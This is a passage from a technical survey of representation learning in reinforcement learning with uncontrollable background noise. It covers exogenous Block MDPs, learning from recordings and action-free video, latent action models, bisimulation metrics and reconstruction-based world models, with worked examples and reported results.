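| STEEL | Never | Deterministic, every state reachable | Known limit on the mixing time | Polynomial number of steps |
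| ExoRL | From a random state | May be random | Observation already split into variables | Polynomial number of episodes |
| Mhammedi and colleagues (2024) | From any earlier observation | May be random | Simulator | Polynomial number of samples |

None of these methods handles images, random dynamics and ordinary episodes together. The first four also require action labels, although *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) studies learning from recordings without them.

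### When the reward depends on something uncontrollable

A representation of only what the agent controls can omit information the agent needs to act well. A traffic light changes regardless of what an approaching car does, and its colour doesn't affect how the car moves, so it is part of the exogenous state. An ideal AC-State encoder would discard it. If the reward penalises driving through a red light, no policy that receives only the encoder's output can reliably avoid the penalty.

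The code can still be useful for exploration. PPE's policy cover takes the agent to every position under all the backgrounds that naturally occur, so the data include the junction with the light red and with the light green. When the reward depends on the background, Efroni and colleagues learn the final policy from the observations themselves, using policy search by dynamic programming, as HOMER does. The amount of data required grows with the number of endogenous states but not exogenous ones. If the reward ignores the background, the agent can plan directly in the learned latent model, which takes less computation.

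A harder case arises when something uncontrollable affects the part of the world that the agent controls. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives the example of a shop with stock x that orders a more units and then faces demand ξ′. Its next stock is

x′ = max(x + a − ξ′, 0).

A shop can't influence demand, but demand changes its stock, so stock and demand do not evolve separately as an Ex-BMDP requires. Moving demand into the endogenous state restores the separation, but if demand is random, the endogenous dynamics are no longer deterministic and the guarantees of PPE, AC-State, ACDF and STEEL no longer hold. The same problem arises when an agent drives a car and a pedestrian may step in front of it.

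In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) study agents that know which variables are exogenous but must still take them into account. They prove that the main term in the total reward lost while learning grows with the number of exogenous states, and that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. If all 20 objects in the walker's background mattered, the agent would have to learn about roughly a million exogenous states.

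Recent systems use action prediction more loosely. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) lists PPE and AC-State among the forerunners of methods that add it to world models, which are networks that predict the consequences of actions. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) train an encoder with a one-step inverse model and a forward model. In tests with coloured dots on a white background, the learned code tracked the dots the agent could move but not one that moved at random. They say that the earlier guarantees do not apply to their setting of continuous states and one-step prediction. In the ring of six rooms, for example, both of their models could predict perfectly even if the encoder merged opposite rooms.

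Their system also aims to discard whatever the agent can't control, which would include the traffic light. *CF-JEPA* (2026) instead uses the inverse model to split the code into controllable and uncontrollable parts, and keeps both. It reports that this makes the world model more robust than the standard inverse loss does.

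## What recorded data and unlabelled video can teach

PPE and STEEL gather their own data, so they can choose actions that don't depend on the background and revisit states they have seen too rarely. An agent that learns from recordings can do neither. A driving dataset contains only what its drivers did, and most internet video doesn't record actions.

### What the recordings have to cover

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of transitions collected by a behaviour policy. Each transition contains an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. Older guarantees require the data to cover everything any policy might do, but Uehara and colleagues require less coverage. Their offline algorithm, Rep-LCB, learns low-rank features as Rep-UCB does, but it subtracts the exploration bonus from the reward instead of adding it, so the agent avoids states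 and actions that are rare in the data.

The guarantee compares the learned policy with any policy π that the data cover. When the true features just identify the latent state and action, coverage is measured by C, the largest ratio of how often π takes an action in a latent state to how often that state and action appear together in the data. The number of transitions needed grows in proportion to ω²C, where 1/ω is the smallest probability that the behaviour policy gives to any action. The data must include every latent state that π visits, but need not include every image of it.

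In recordings of random play on the deterministic 20-level lock, the last move of a policy that always opens the lock appears once in about 4.2 million episodes, so C is 4.2 million for that policy, and ω is 4. If the recorded player instead makes the winning move nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the other three actions at random, C is at most about 8 and ω is 30, so ω²C falls from 67 million to about 7,400. But if the player never makes a mistake, ω is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

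### When the recorded actions depend on the background

*Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACRO, a multi-step inverse model trained on recorded data. Like AC-State, ACRO predicts an action from the current observation and a later one, but its codes are continuous and have no bottleneck. It outperformed the alternatives on datasets with a different background video in every episode, and on images of nine agents where the actions controlled only one.

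As with AC-State, the encoder can safely ignore the background only if the behaviour policy's actions didn't depend on it. Suppose the ducks are equally often on the left and right of a fork, the recorded walker turned towards them nine times in ten, and later images don't show which way it turned. Encoding the ducks' position then reduces the average log loss for predicting the turn from 0.69 to 0.33, so training favours encoding it.

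This dependence can be useful. If a driver brakes at red lights, the action depends on the colour of the light, so the encoder keeps the light even though the car can't affect it. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* notes that experts may similarly rely on an uncontrollable feature because it matters for the reward. However, the prediction loss also leads the encoder to keep the ducks, since they too are correlated with the action. Imitation learning has the same problem, known there as causal confusion.

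Extra information in the code can also do harm. Like GOLF, many offline algorithms need a class of value functions that contains the result of applying one step of dynamic programming to any of its members. Islam and colleagues prove that a code for the endogenous state alone meets this condition, while a more detailed code may not. For example, if a code records where the ducks are but not which way they are swimming, its current value is not enough to predict its next one, so the result of one step of dynamic programming may depend on the missing direction.

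### Learning a decoder from video alone

*Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that trains a decoder on video, freezes it, and passes its codes to an ordinary algorithm for small MDPs. The paper assumes that the videos show every reachable latent state reasonably often, that the people in them don't react to noise, and that any two states lead to noticeably different futures.

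If the noise is independent from frame to frame, as in a Block MDP, two common methods provably recover the latent states from a polynomial number of videos. Forward modelling predicts a later frame from the current code. Temporal contrastive learning classifies pairs of frames as coming from the same video or from different ones, much like HOMER's imposter test without the action. The number of episodes the agent must then play doesn't depend on log|Φ|, because the decoder was already learned from the videos.

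If the noise is correlated over time, even unlimited video may not be enough. In the nine-maze environment, AC-State used action labels to identify the agent it controlled. Without them, all nine agents look equally controllable, so the decoder has to keep the joint state of all nine mazes. Misra and colleagues prove that, for any ε, a method whose decoder has at most 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) codes loses more than ε in value in some environment of this kind. For ε = 0.01 the limit is about 17 million codes, and for ε = 0.005 it is about 6 × 10^14. The result applies to an agent that observes the world only through the frozen decoder. An agent that returns to the images and uses its own actions can learn, but it still has to train a decoder itself.

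The experiments used a grid world and a first-person shooting game with ten coloured diamonds drawn over the picture. When the diamonds moved along predictable paths, contrastive learning failed completely, probably because the diamonds alone were enough to tell whether two frames belonged together. Forward modelling still worked, but in the grid world its performance was much lower and fell further as the diamonds grew. When the diamonds jumped at random in every frame, the performance of forward modelling dropped only slightly. ACRO, which used the actions, performed well throughout.

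### Comparing agents with different habits

*Offline Action-Free Learning* avoids the impossibility result by using videos of two agents that behave differently. The background moves the same way in both sets of videos, but whatever the agents control moves differently, and the paper's algorithm, CRAFT, relies on this difference.

Suppose every episode starts in the same place and leads to room 1 or room 2. Agent A goes to room 1 in 70% of its videos and agent B in 40%. With equally many videos of each, an image of room 1 comes from A with probability 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or 64%, and an image of room 2 with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or 33%. The background doesn't change these probabilities, because neither agent affects it or reacts to it. A classifier that learns to guess which agent's video an image comes from therefore learns to tell the rooms apart.

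Repeating this step by step could multiply the errors, since images misclassified at one step distort the training data for the next. CRAFT instead trains a separate model on the full data for each pair of consecutive steps. The model estimates the log-odds that A rather than B produced a given pair of frames. Pairs that show the same latent transition have the same odds, so their estimates form a cluster. CRAFT starts from the known first state and follows the clusters forward. When a classifier cannot distinguish the images at the ends of two clusters, CRAFT treats those ends as the same state. The number of misclassified videos then grows only linearly with episode length.

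The guarantee assumes deterministic endogenous dynamics, a fixed start and two agents that ignore the background. Both agents must make every possible transition reasonably often. In every state, their relative preference between any two next states must also differ by a factor of at least e^α. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on the number of possible backgrounds, but it grows as 1/α⁴, so halving α requires 16 times as many. The condition on preferences is demanding because competent agents tend to behave alike wherever only one action makes sense.

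The evidence for CRAFT so far comes from a toy problem in which the learner has to find the one controllable bit among 128. Some of the other bits are decoys that identify the agent about as well as the controllable bit does but don't reveal the state. CRAFT's decoder was 86.4% accurate with 500 videos of each agent, 97.7% with 1,000 and over 99.9% with 5,000. A simpler method, which picks the bits that best identify the agent from a pair of frames, fell from 87.4% to 82.1% as the data grew.

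Differences between agents can also reveal the actions themselves. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a television that changes channel by itself or because someone uses a remote control. If the channel changes in 30% of steps, the viewer may be pressing a reliable remote 30% of the time or an unreliable one 60% of the time, and video of one viewer cannot settle which. For several viewers e, the observed probabilities are

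P(x′ | x, e) = Σ P(x′ | x, a) · π_e(a | x),

where the sum runs over the hidden actions a. The effects of the actions are the same for everyone and only the policies π_e differ. Schur proves that if there are at least as many viewers as actions and their habits are varied enough, these probabilities determine both the effects and the policies, up to relabelling. The theorem assumes that the learner knows the probabilities exactly, so it doesn't bound the amount of video needed.

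### Latent action models

Practical systems more often infer a code for the missing action directly from the frames. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) analyses LAPO, a three-stage method by Schmidt and Jiang on which many of these latent action models build.

1. An inverse model takes two consecutive frames, x and x′, and outputs a code z, the latent action. A forward model takes x and z and predicts x′. Training adjusts both models to minimise the squared error of the prediction.
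2. The inverse model labels all the video with codes, and a policy learns to predict the code from the current frame.
3. A small set of recordings with real actions trains a final component that translates codes into actions.

The method can fail even when nothing moves except the agent. A large enough code can copy the next frame. If an expert always takes the same action in a given situation, the forward model can predict the next frame without the code, so the code may carry no information. Lachapelle proves that a version with discrete codes recovers the true actions if their effects are deterministic and always distinct. The proof also requires each action to occur over a connected range of frames, and the ranges of any two actions to overlap.

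### How a moving background takes over the code

Suppose a robot arm moves in front of a television. The forward model has to predict the whole next frame, including the picture on the screen. The current frame doesn't determine what the screen will show next, so the missing information can reach the forward model only through z.

If the code can hold only one number, and leaving out the arm's movement adds 1 to the squared error while leaving out the television adds 4, training produces a code for the television because that gives the smaller error. In the second stage, the policy learns to predict what is on television. In the third, the code contains almost no information about the arm to translate using the labelled recordings.

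Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* that this happens when both models are linear and the changes are unrelated to the current frame. Training then amounts to principal component analysis of the differences between frames, which keeps the directions with the most variation, whatever their cause. Independent sensor noise does little harm, because it adds equally to every direction and leaves their order unchanged. In a simulation with eight action variables and eight background variables, the code captured the actions first when the background's movements were half as large as the agent's, and the background first when they were twice as large. In the second case, codes of every size included background movement.

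In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) extend the linear analysis to exogenous Block MDPs. They prove that if the background varies in every direction of the observation space, every code that minimises the prediction error contains information about the next background. They also tested a large latent action model on real robot recordings, paired with edited copies that showed a different robot making the same movement. They gave the inverse model an original frame followed by an edited one, then gave the forward model the resulting code and the original frame. If the code contained only the action, the prediction should have shown the original robot, but it looked like the edited one. Compared with normal predictions of each target, accuracy fell by 7.3 decibels against the original next frame (roughly a fivefold increase in squared error), but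 by only 1.9 decibels against the edited one.

The average size of the background's contribution is the probability that the background changes, multiplied by the average squared change in the representation when it does. The video fixes that probability, but an encoder that responds less to the background reduces the squared change, so the analysis suggests intervening on the encoder. In the tests, models that used features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, focused more on the objects being handled than models that used raw pixels.

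Lee and colleagues also explain two changes to the training objective. The first infers a code from one view of a movement and uses it to predict the next frame of another view with a different background. This favours changes common to both views, but it needs paired recordings. The second trains the code to predict something that hardly depends on the background, such as the true action or the apparent motion of each pixel (optical flow). Flow over the whole image would also include the television's motion, so it needs to be restricted to the agent. In a small nonlinear grid world, both changes kept the codes consistent as the background noise grew, while the standard model encoded more and more of the noise.

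### What a few action labels buy

The third stage of LAPO already needs some action labels. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) used these labels at an earlier stage, by also training the codes to predict the true action wherever a label exists. They tested this on four simulated bodies with videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changing colours.

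Label-free improvements to the model, including much larger codes, made the true action eight times easier to read from the code with a linear function, but the resulting policies were only slightly better than simple imitation of the few labelled recordings. Reading out the action this way tests whether the code contains it, but not how much other information the code contains. With labels for about 2.5% of the data during the first stage, average performance rose 4.2-fold, to 44% of what imitation achieved with every action labelled. Labels also made small codes workable, as shrinking the code from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% with labels and 63% without them.

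The labels did not remove the background from the whole representation, since the researchers could still reconstruct it from the model's encoding of each frame. The benefit also did not carry over well to new bodies. When the model trained on video of three bodies and the labels came from a fourth, the policy was no better than one trained from scratch on those labels.

### Pointing out the agent

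Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, replace action labels in the first stage with an outline of the agent. A person draws a box around the agent in the first frame, and SAM 2.1, a pretrained segmentation model, marks its pixels in the rest of the video. The method, MaskLAM, changes LAPO's loss to

‖M ⊙ (x̂′ − x′)‖² / ‖M‖₁,

where x̂′ is the predicted next frame and M is 1 on the agent's pixels and 0 elsewhere. Errors on the television no longer count, so encoding it cannot reduce the loss. The inverse model still receives the whole image, because contact with the ground or an object can help explain how the agent moved.

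The table gives results with moving backgrounds on the Distracting Control Suite, which simulates moving bodies, and on robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Probe error is the error of a linear function that predicts the true action from the code, scaled so that always guessing the average scores 1. Return and success are percentages of the expert's. LAPO-Slots separates the image into objects and masks the input, and LAOM-Labels is the method of Nikulin and colleagues with 128,000 action labels.

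| Method | Control Suite: probe error | Control Suite: return | Meta-World: probe error | Meta-World: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.51 | 8% | 0.31 | 64% |
| LAPO-Slots | 0.66 | 5% | 0.25 | 83% |
| MaskLAM with SAM 2.1 | 0.23 | 36% | 0.09 | 83% |
| LAOM-Labels | 0.22 | 57% | 0.14 | 78% |

Perfect masks from the simulator worked only slightly better than SAM's. On Meta-World, MaskLAM came close to its best performance with 2,000 labels in the final stage, while LAPO and LAPO-Slots needed nearly 100 times as many to match it. Probe error does not reliably predict how well the policy performs. LAPO-Slots matched MaskLAM's success on Meta-World with almost three times the error, and LAOM-Labels scored much higher than MaskLAM on the Control Suite with about the same error. Fechner and colleagues suggest that training on true actions makes the code more robust when the policy's mistakes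 lead it to unfamiliar situations.

MaskLAM is consistent with the impossibility result because the box adds information that the video lacks. In the nine-maze environment, a box would show which agent the learner will control. The method therefore depends on someone knowing what the agent is, and on the agent's pixels being separable from the background. Shrinking or expanding the masks by up to three pixels still left the probe error below that of the other label-free methods. A segmenter that starts tracking the wrong object would be a more serious problem, because the loss would then train the code to describe that object's movements.

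## Measuring similarity by behaviour: bisimulation metrics

Action labels and outlines of the agent identify what the agent controls, but a task can also depend on something it doesn't control, such as a traffic light. Reward can identify both, and an encoder can use it by placing observations close together when they lead to similar immediate and future rewards.

Exact bisimulation treats two states as either equivalent or different, with no degrees in between. Two states whose rewards differ by a millionth belong to different groups, and so do any two states that reach those groups with different probabilities. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first appeared in 2004) replaced this yes-or-no test with a distance between states.

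### Defining the distance

In the form given in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the bisimulation metric d satisfies

d(x, y) = maxₐ ( |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ · W_d(P(· | x, a), P(· | y, a)) ).

W_d is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The definition is circular, since d appears on both sides. To solve it, one can set all distances to zero and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to a unique fixed point. At this fixed point, two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

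Suppose two states are absorbing, meaning that every action leads back to the same state, and one pays 0.5 at each step while the other pays 0.6. With γ = 0.9, the distance between them satisfies

d = 0.1 + 0.9d,

so d = 1. The repeated calculation gives 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271, and approaches 1. The values of the two states are 5 and 6, which also differ by 1.

The distance always bounds the difference in optimal value:

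|V*(x) − V*(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

For any action, the immediate rewards differ by at most the first term in the definition. If the bound holds for the next states, their average values differ by at most the Wasserstein term, which is the distance between the two next-state distributions. Ferns and colleagues also bound the error from merging states. In the scale used here, if every state in a group is within ε of one chosen member, the optimal values in the merged model are within 2ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 1, and the highest possible value is 10.

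They compared the metric with a simpler one that counts any difference in where two states lead in full, even if the destinations are nearly alike. On a 5 × 5 grid with γ = 0.9, the simpler metric jumped from merging no states to merging all of them as the tolerance grew, while the Wasserstein metric merged them gradually. But the simpler metric was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute. Computing the Wasserstein metric exactly takes time that grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states. For the 3.1 million strings at one level of the 20-level lock, that is at least 10^26 operations.

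### Training an encoder to match the metric

The maximum over actions causes another difficulty. It is hard to compute when actions are continuous, and it counts differences that a sensible agent would never encounter. If the best action has the same consequences in two rooms but some foolish action pays 0 in one and 0.9 in the other, the rooms are at least 0.9 apart. Castro's policy-dependent version, from 2020, averages over the actions of a policy π instead:

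d_π(x, y) = |R_π(x) − R_π(y)| + γ · W(P_π(· | x), P_π(· | y)).

This distance bounds the difference in value under π, not under the optimal policy.

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trains an encoder φ so that distances between codes match this metric. It draws random pairs of recorded transitions and minimises

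( ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(xⱼ)‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ · W₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ) )².

Here P̂ᵢ and P̂ⱼ are a learned model's predictions of the next codes. The model predicts Gaussian distributions because the 2-Wasserstein distance W₂ between two Gaussians has a simple formula in terms of their means and spreads. Training moves the distance between the two current codes towards the target, treating the target as fixed. DBC alternates this step with updates to the dynamics model and to a policy trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

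The exact metric discards distractors that don't affect the reward. Suppose two images show the walker at the same point on the path, one with ducks on the left and one with ducks on the right, and the reward doesn't depend on the ducks. The repeated calculation starts with all distances at zero. In each round, the two images have equal rewards for each action, and their possible next images can be paired so that both images in a pair show the same new position. Images with the same position therefore stay at distance zero. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proves this for exogenous Block MDPs whose reward doesn't depend on the background. If the reward depends on a traffic light, images with red and green lights are a positive distance apart, so the encoder has to keep the light.

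For the policy-dependent metric, the proof holds only if the policy also does not depend on the background. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and another gives a reward of 1 a step later, so the two are equal in value at γ = 0.9. A policy that takes the first action when the ducks are on the left and the second when they are on the right can be optimal, but under its metric the two images are at least 0.9 apart. An encoder that matches this metric must therefore encode where the ducks are. The inverse models went wrong because of the same kind of dependence.

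The original experiments favoured DBC when there were distractors. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated moving bodies, a method that reconstructs images generally did best against plain backgrounds, but DBC did substantially better than the alternatives when natural videos played behind the body. An encoder trained with moving circles in the background also worked when videos replaced them. In a photorealistic driving simulator, DBC travelled 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC on raw images and 107 for DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and the next code. But DeepMDP had less intense crashes than DBC, and the learning curves for this test come from only three runs.

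### When every reward looks the same

The policy-dependent metric can fail badly when rewards are sparse. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) proves that no distance can exceed the largest difference in expected reward under the policy, divided by 1 − γ. If the policy never finds a reward, every distance is zero, and an encoder that matches the metric perfectly gives all observations the same code. A policy that acts on this code must treat every observation alike, which makes it even less likely to find the reward.

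They also show that, for deterministic dynamics, the average distance between visited states equals the average difference in reward divided by 1 − γ. If γ = 0.99 and the rewards differ by 1 in only one in 10,000 pairs of states, the average distance is 0.01, although the largest possible distance is 100.

Restoring the maximum over actions makes the true metric separate the good states of the combination lock from the dead one, because some sequence of actions leads from the good states to a reward. But an agent that has never seen the reward cannot estimate that difference, so merging all the states still fits its data.

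The codes can also explode. The training target includes distances between predicted codes, so if the dynamics model places its predictions too far apart, the encoder spreads the codes out to match. The next predictions may then be even further apart. The remedy of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong follows from the limit on distances. They restrict the length of every code, including predicted ones, to

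(R_max − R_min) / (2(1 − γ)).

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 50, so no two codes can be more than 100 apart.

To counter collapse, they add an intrinsic reward equal to the dynamics model's prediction error, up to a ceiling. Rewards then differ between familiar and unfamiliar situations even before the agent finds the task's reward. They also train the encoder so that a one-step inverse model can predict the agent's actions from its codes. The intrinsic reward makes the encoder temporarily measure similarity for a changing reward that differs from the task's, but this effect should fade as the dynamics model's predictions improve.

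They tested these changes on a pole-balancing task that gave a reward only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC failed even without distractors. SAC succeeded until they added random numbers to the observation, while the length limit combined with intrinsic reward still worked. On a task of driving a car up a hill, also with random numbers added, methods without intrinsic reward made no progress, and DBC with only intrinsic reward added was unstable. Adding the length limit solved the task, and the inverse model made learning faster and more stable.

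### The cost of finding the reward

These tasks do not show how the approach would perform on a long combination lock. While the code is collapsed, the agent explores at random, and the number of episodes it needs to see one reward doubles with each extra level. This doubling is consistent with Modi and colleagues' exponential worst case for learning a reward-sensitive bisimulation. Intrinsic reward may speed up the search, but Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong do not prove that it avoids the exponential growth.

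It is safer to explore with a representation that does not depend on reward, such as one based on Misra and colleagues' kinematic inseparability. Once the agent has data from every state, it can learn a task-specific representation. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) keeps the recursive form of the bisimulation metric but replaces reward with controllability, so that states are close when actions have similar effects in them, now and later. Unlike multi-step inverse models, this method doesn't require the user to choose a number of steps. However, its training objective, like AC-State's, does not require the representation to keep the traffic light.

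### Errors in the learned dynamics

DBC calculates its targets with a learned model, so errors in the model distort the metric. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong bound the resulting error in value when states with nearby codes are merged. Let E be the largest Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted next states. If everything else is perfect, the error is at most

2γE / (1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.9 and E = 0.01, the bound is 1.8, while the highest possible value is 10. For γ = 0.99 and the same E, the bound is 198, which exceeds the highest possible value of 100, so it guarantees nothing.

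One remedy is to give the Wasserstein term a weight c below γ, so that the model's errors accumulate over fewer steps. The metric then gives less weight to differences that appear later, and the bound gains a penalty of 2(γ − c)/((1 − γ)(1 − c)). For γ = 0.9 and c = 0.5 the penalty is 16, again more than the highest possible value. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong nevertheless got surprisingly strong results with smaller weights, so the bound is a poor guide to the best setting. They also point out that DBC mixes two kinds of distance and uses W₂ where the earlier proofs use the ordinary Wasserstein distance, so those proofs do not guarantee that its target metric exists.

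### Later versions of the metric

A different problem remains even if the model is perfect. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states in which the policy chooses between actions a₁ and a₂ with equal probability. In one state, a₁ gives a reward of 1 and a₂ gives 0, and in the other the rewards are swapped. The expected reward is ½ in both states and the policy-dependent distance between them is zero, so the encoder may merge them even though they require different actions.

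The revision averages the absolute difference in reward over pairs of actions instead of comparing the two states' average rewards. In the example, this gives ½, but it also gives ½ when either state is compared with itself, because the two actions are drawn independently. At the level of states, the formula therefore doesn't single out the pair that needs separating. The practical method avoids this by applying its loss to joint codes for a state and an action. Action a₁ gives a reward of 1 in one state but not in the other, so those codes have to differ. The method also learns how to weight rewards and next states, and the proof of convergence still holds if this weighting converges or changes only slightly from step to step. The revision improved two existing methods, but the comparison used nine control tasks in their default setting with three runs each, so it is weak evidence about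 distractors.

Other successors change how training uses the distances. In *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) assign observations to learned prototypes according to approximate bisimulation distances, and train the encoder to predict the assignments. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation encoder to a world model so that an agent can plan without relying on irrelevant visual features.

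### A large test of whether the metric helps

Most of these methods combine a metric with other training losses, so we can't tell from a high score which part helped. Luo and colleagues compared five metric methods with two baselines that use no metric, SAC and DeepMDP, under the same conditions. The five methods were DBC, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's length-limited version of it (DBC-normed), MICo, RAP and SimSR. MICo avoids the Wasserstein calculation by comparing independently drawn next observations, although this can put an observation at a positive distance from itself. RAP corrects the estimated reward difference for randomness in the policy's actions. SimSR gives every code length one and compares codes by direction.

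The study covered 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with numerical observations and 14 with images, in 370 combinations of task and noise. The numerical observations included between 2 and 128 added random variables, and a harder version mixed these with the true state through a random matrix. The image tasks used plain backgrounds, photographs, videos or random pixels, and the background filled 93% to almost 100% of each image. Each combination was run 12 times for numerical observations and five times for images.

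Besides reward, the researchers measured how well each encoder ignored noise. Let P be the average distance between codes for observations with the same task-relevant state but different noise, and N the average distance between codes for random pairs of observations. The denoising factor is

(N − P) / (N + P).

A perfect encoder scores 1. The score is 0.5 if P is 1 and N is 3, and 0 if changing the noise moves the code as much as changing everything does.

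SimSR did best on most numerical tasks and RAP on most image tasks, while SAC and DeepMDP were competitive on both. DBC was consistently the worst. RAP's success is little evidence that metric learning helps, because the study kept RAP's published settings, which almost switch it off.

The researchers then added layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each code to a standard mean and spread. The table shows their average results over six numerical tasks with 32 noise variables of standard deviation 8. The maximum reward is 1,000.

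| Method | Uses a metric | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

Layer normalisation more than doubled DeepMDP's average reward and brought it level with SimSR, which already normalises its codes. Both methods use self-prediction, which trains the code to predict the next code, and SimSR's performance depended heavily on this loss. The comparison between DeepMDP and DBC is especially unfavourable to the metric, because DBC in this study used the same prediction losses as DeepMDP plus a metric loss, yet earned less than half as much reward.

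To isolate the metric's effect, Luo and colleagues trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, using data from a SAC agent that did not use the encoder's output. Every method therefore learned from data collected in the same way, regardless of how good its encoder was. The metrics removed some noise, but less than self-prediction alone did, and adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no further improvement. The metrics also increased computing time. On images, an update took twice as long with DBC as with SAC, and 1.4 times as long with DeepMDP.

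### What remains of the earlier claims

The theorem that an exact bisimulation metric ignores distractors still holds, but the study undermines the claim that learned approximations make deep agents robust by ignoring distractors. It also weakens the evidence from the usual benchmark, because grayscale videos, the most common distraction in earlier papers, were hardly more difficult for SAC and DeepMDP than a plain background. Random pixels were the hardest background when training and testing used the same kind of noise. When the test backgrounds were new, colour videos reduced performance much more than grayscale ones, and every method struggled after training on a single photograph.

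Luo and colleagues left out the intrinsic reward and inverse model of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, so their results do not show whether those remedies prevent collapse under sparse reward. They also kept each method's published settings, which were mostly tuned for images and may have put some methods at a disadvantage on numerical tasks. The main isolated experiment used noise that was independent from step to step, so it does not show whether self-prediction would also outperform the metrics against a correlated background such as the ducks.

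## Reconstruction, contrast and self-prediction in deep reinforcement learning

Four common ways to train an encoder on pixels are reconstructing the image, recognising which images belong together, self-prediction, and learning from reward alone. When Luo and colleagues compared training losses, self-prediction removed more noise than any bisimulation metric. Each of the four losses favours different information, and the 20-level combination lock, with three state bits and 20 coin flips, helps to show what information each can discard.

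### Reconstructing the image

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses the image, and a reconstruction network, which rebuilds it from the code. The Dreamer agents of Hafner and colleagues combine this with a world model. At each step, a recurrent network summarises the past in a vector hₜ, and the encoder uses hₜ and the new image xₜ to choose a code zₜ. The loss of DreamerV3, as Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, set it out, is in simplified form

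−ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ, cₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + β · KL( q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ).

The first term measures how badly the code reconstructs the image. The second does the same for the reward rₜ and for cₜ, which records whether the episode continues. The third is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the code inferred from the image differs from the model's earlier prediction. The policy then trains on imagined sequences of codes, without generating any images.

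A code that allows perfect reconstruction keeps all the information in the observation. Ni and colleagues prove that when observations are Markov, such a code also preserves rewards, action values and the dynamics. If the code is too small for perfect reconstruction, minimising the loss preserves mainly whatever affects the most pixels. In a 64 × 64 image, a ball two pixels wide covers four of the 4,096 pixels, so leaving it out adds very little to the loss, even if the whole game depends on the ball.

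### A code that stores only noise

Misra and colleagues give a Block MDP with two latent states in which an autoencoder can miss the state completely. The first bit of each observation is the state, and the other bits are fresh coin flips. The autoencoder's code has one bit, which is enough to identify the state.

Suppose there are 20 coin flips and the two states are equally common. If the code stores the state, the reconstruction network has to guess all 20 flips and gets 10 wrong on average. If the code stores one of the flips instead, the network has to guess the state and the other 19 flips, and again gets 10 wrong on average, so the two codes have the same expected loss.

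If one state occurs 90% of the time, storing noise instead of the state gives fewer errors on average, however much data is available. The network can always predict the common state and be wrong only 10% of the time. A code that stores a flip therefore leaves 9.5 + 0.1 = 9.6 errors on average, compared with 10 for the code that stores the state.

Exploration makes the imbalance worse, because the states an explorer most needs to recognise are rare and reconstruction gains little from encoding them. Under random play, good states are so rare at level 20 of the lock that storing whether the state is good or dead would prevent only one error per 524,288 observations, while storing a coin flip would prevent one per two observations.

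DreamerV3 has a much larger code. In the configuration used in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), the code has 32 variables with 32 possible values each, or 160 bits, so all 23 bits of the lock would fit. The KL term only weakly discourages unpredictable codes. If the reconstruction network outputs a probability for each bit, storing a coin flip improves the first term by ln 2, or 0.69. It increases the KL divergence by the same amount, but the divergence has a weight of only 0.1 when it trains the encoder, so the added penalty is at most 0.07. Training therefore favors an encoder that stores every coin flip along with the state. A policy network can learn to ignore the flips, but an agent that counts visits to such codes is again counting observations instead of states.

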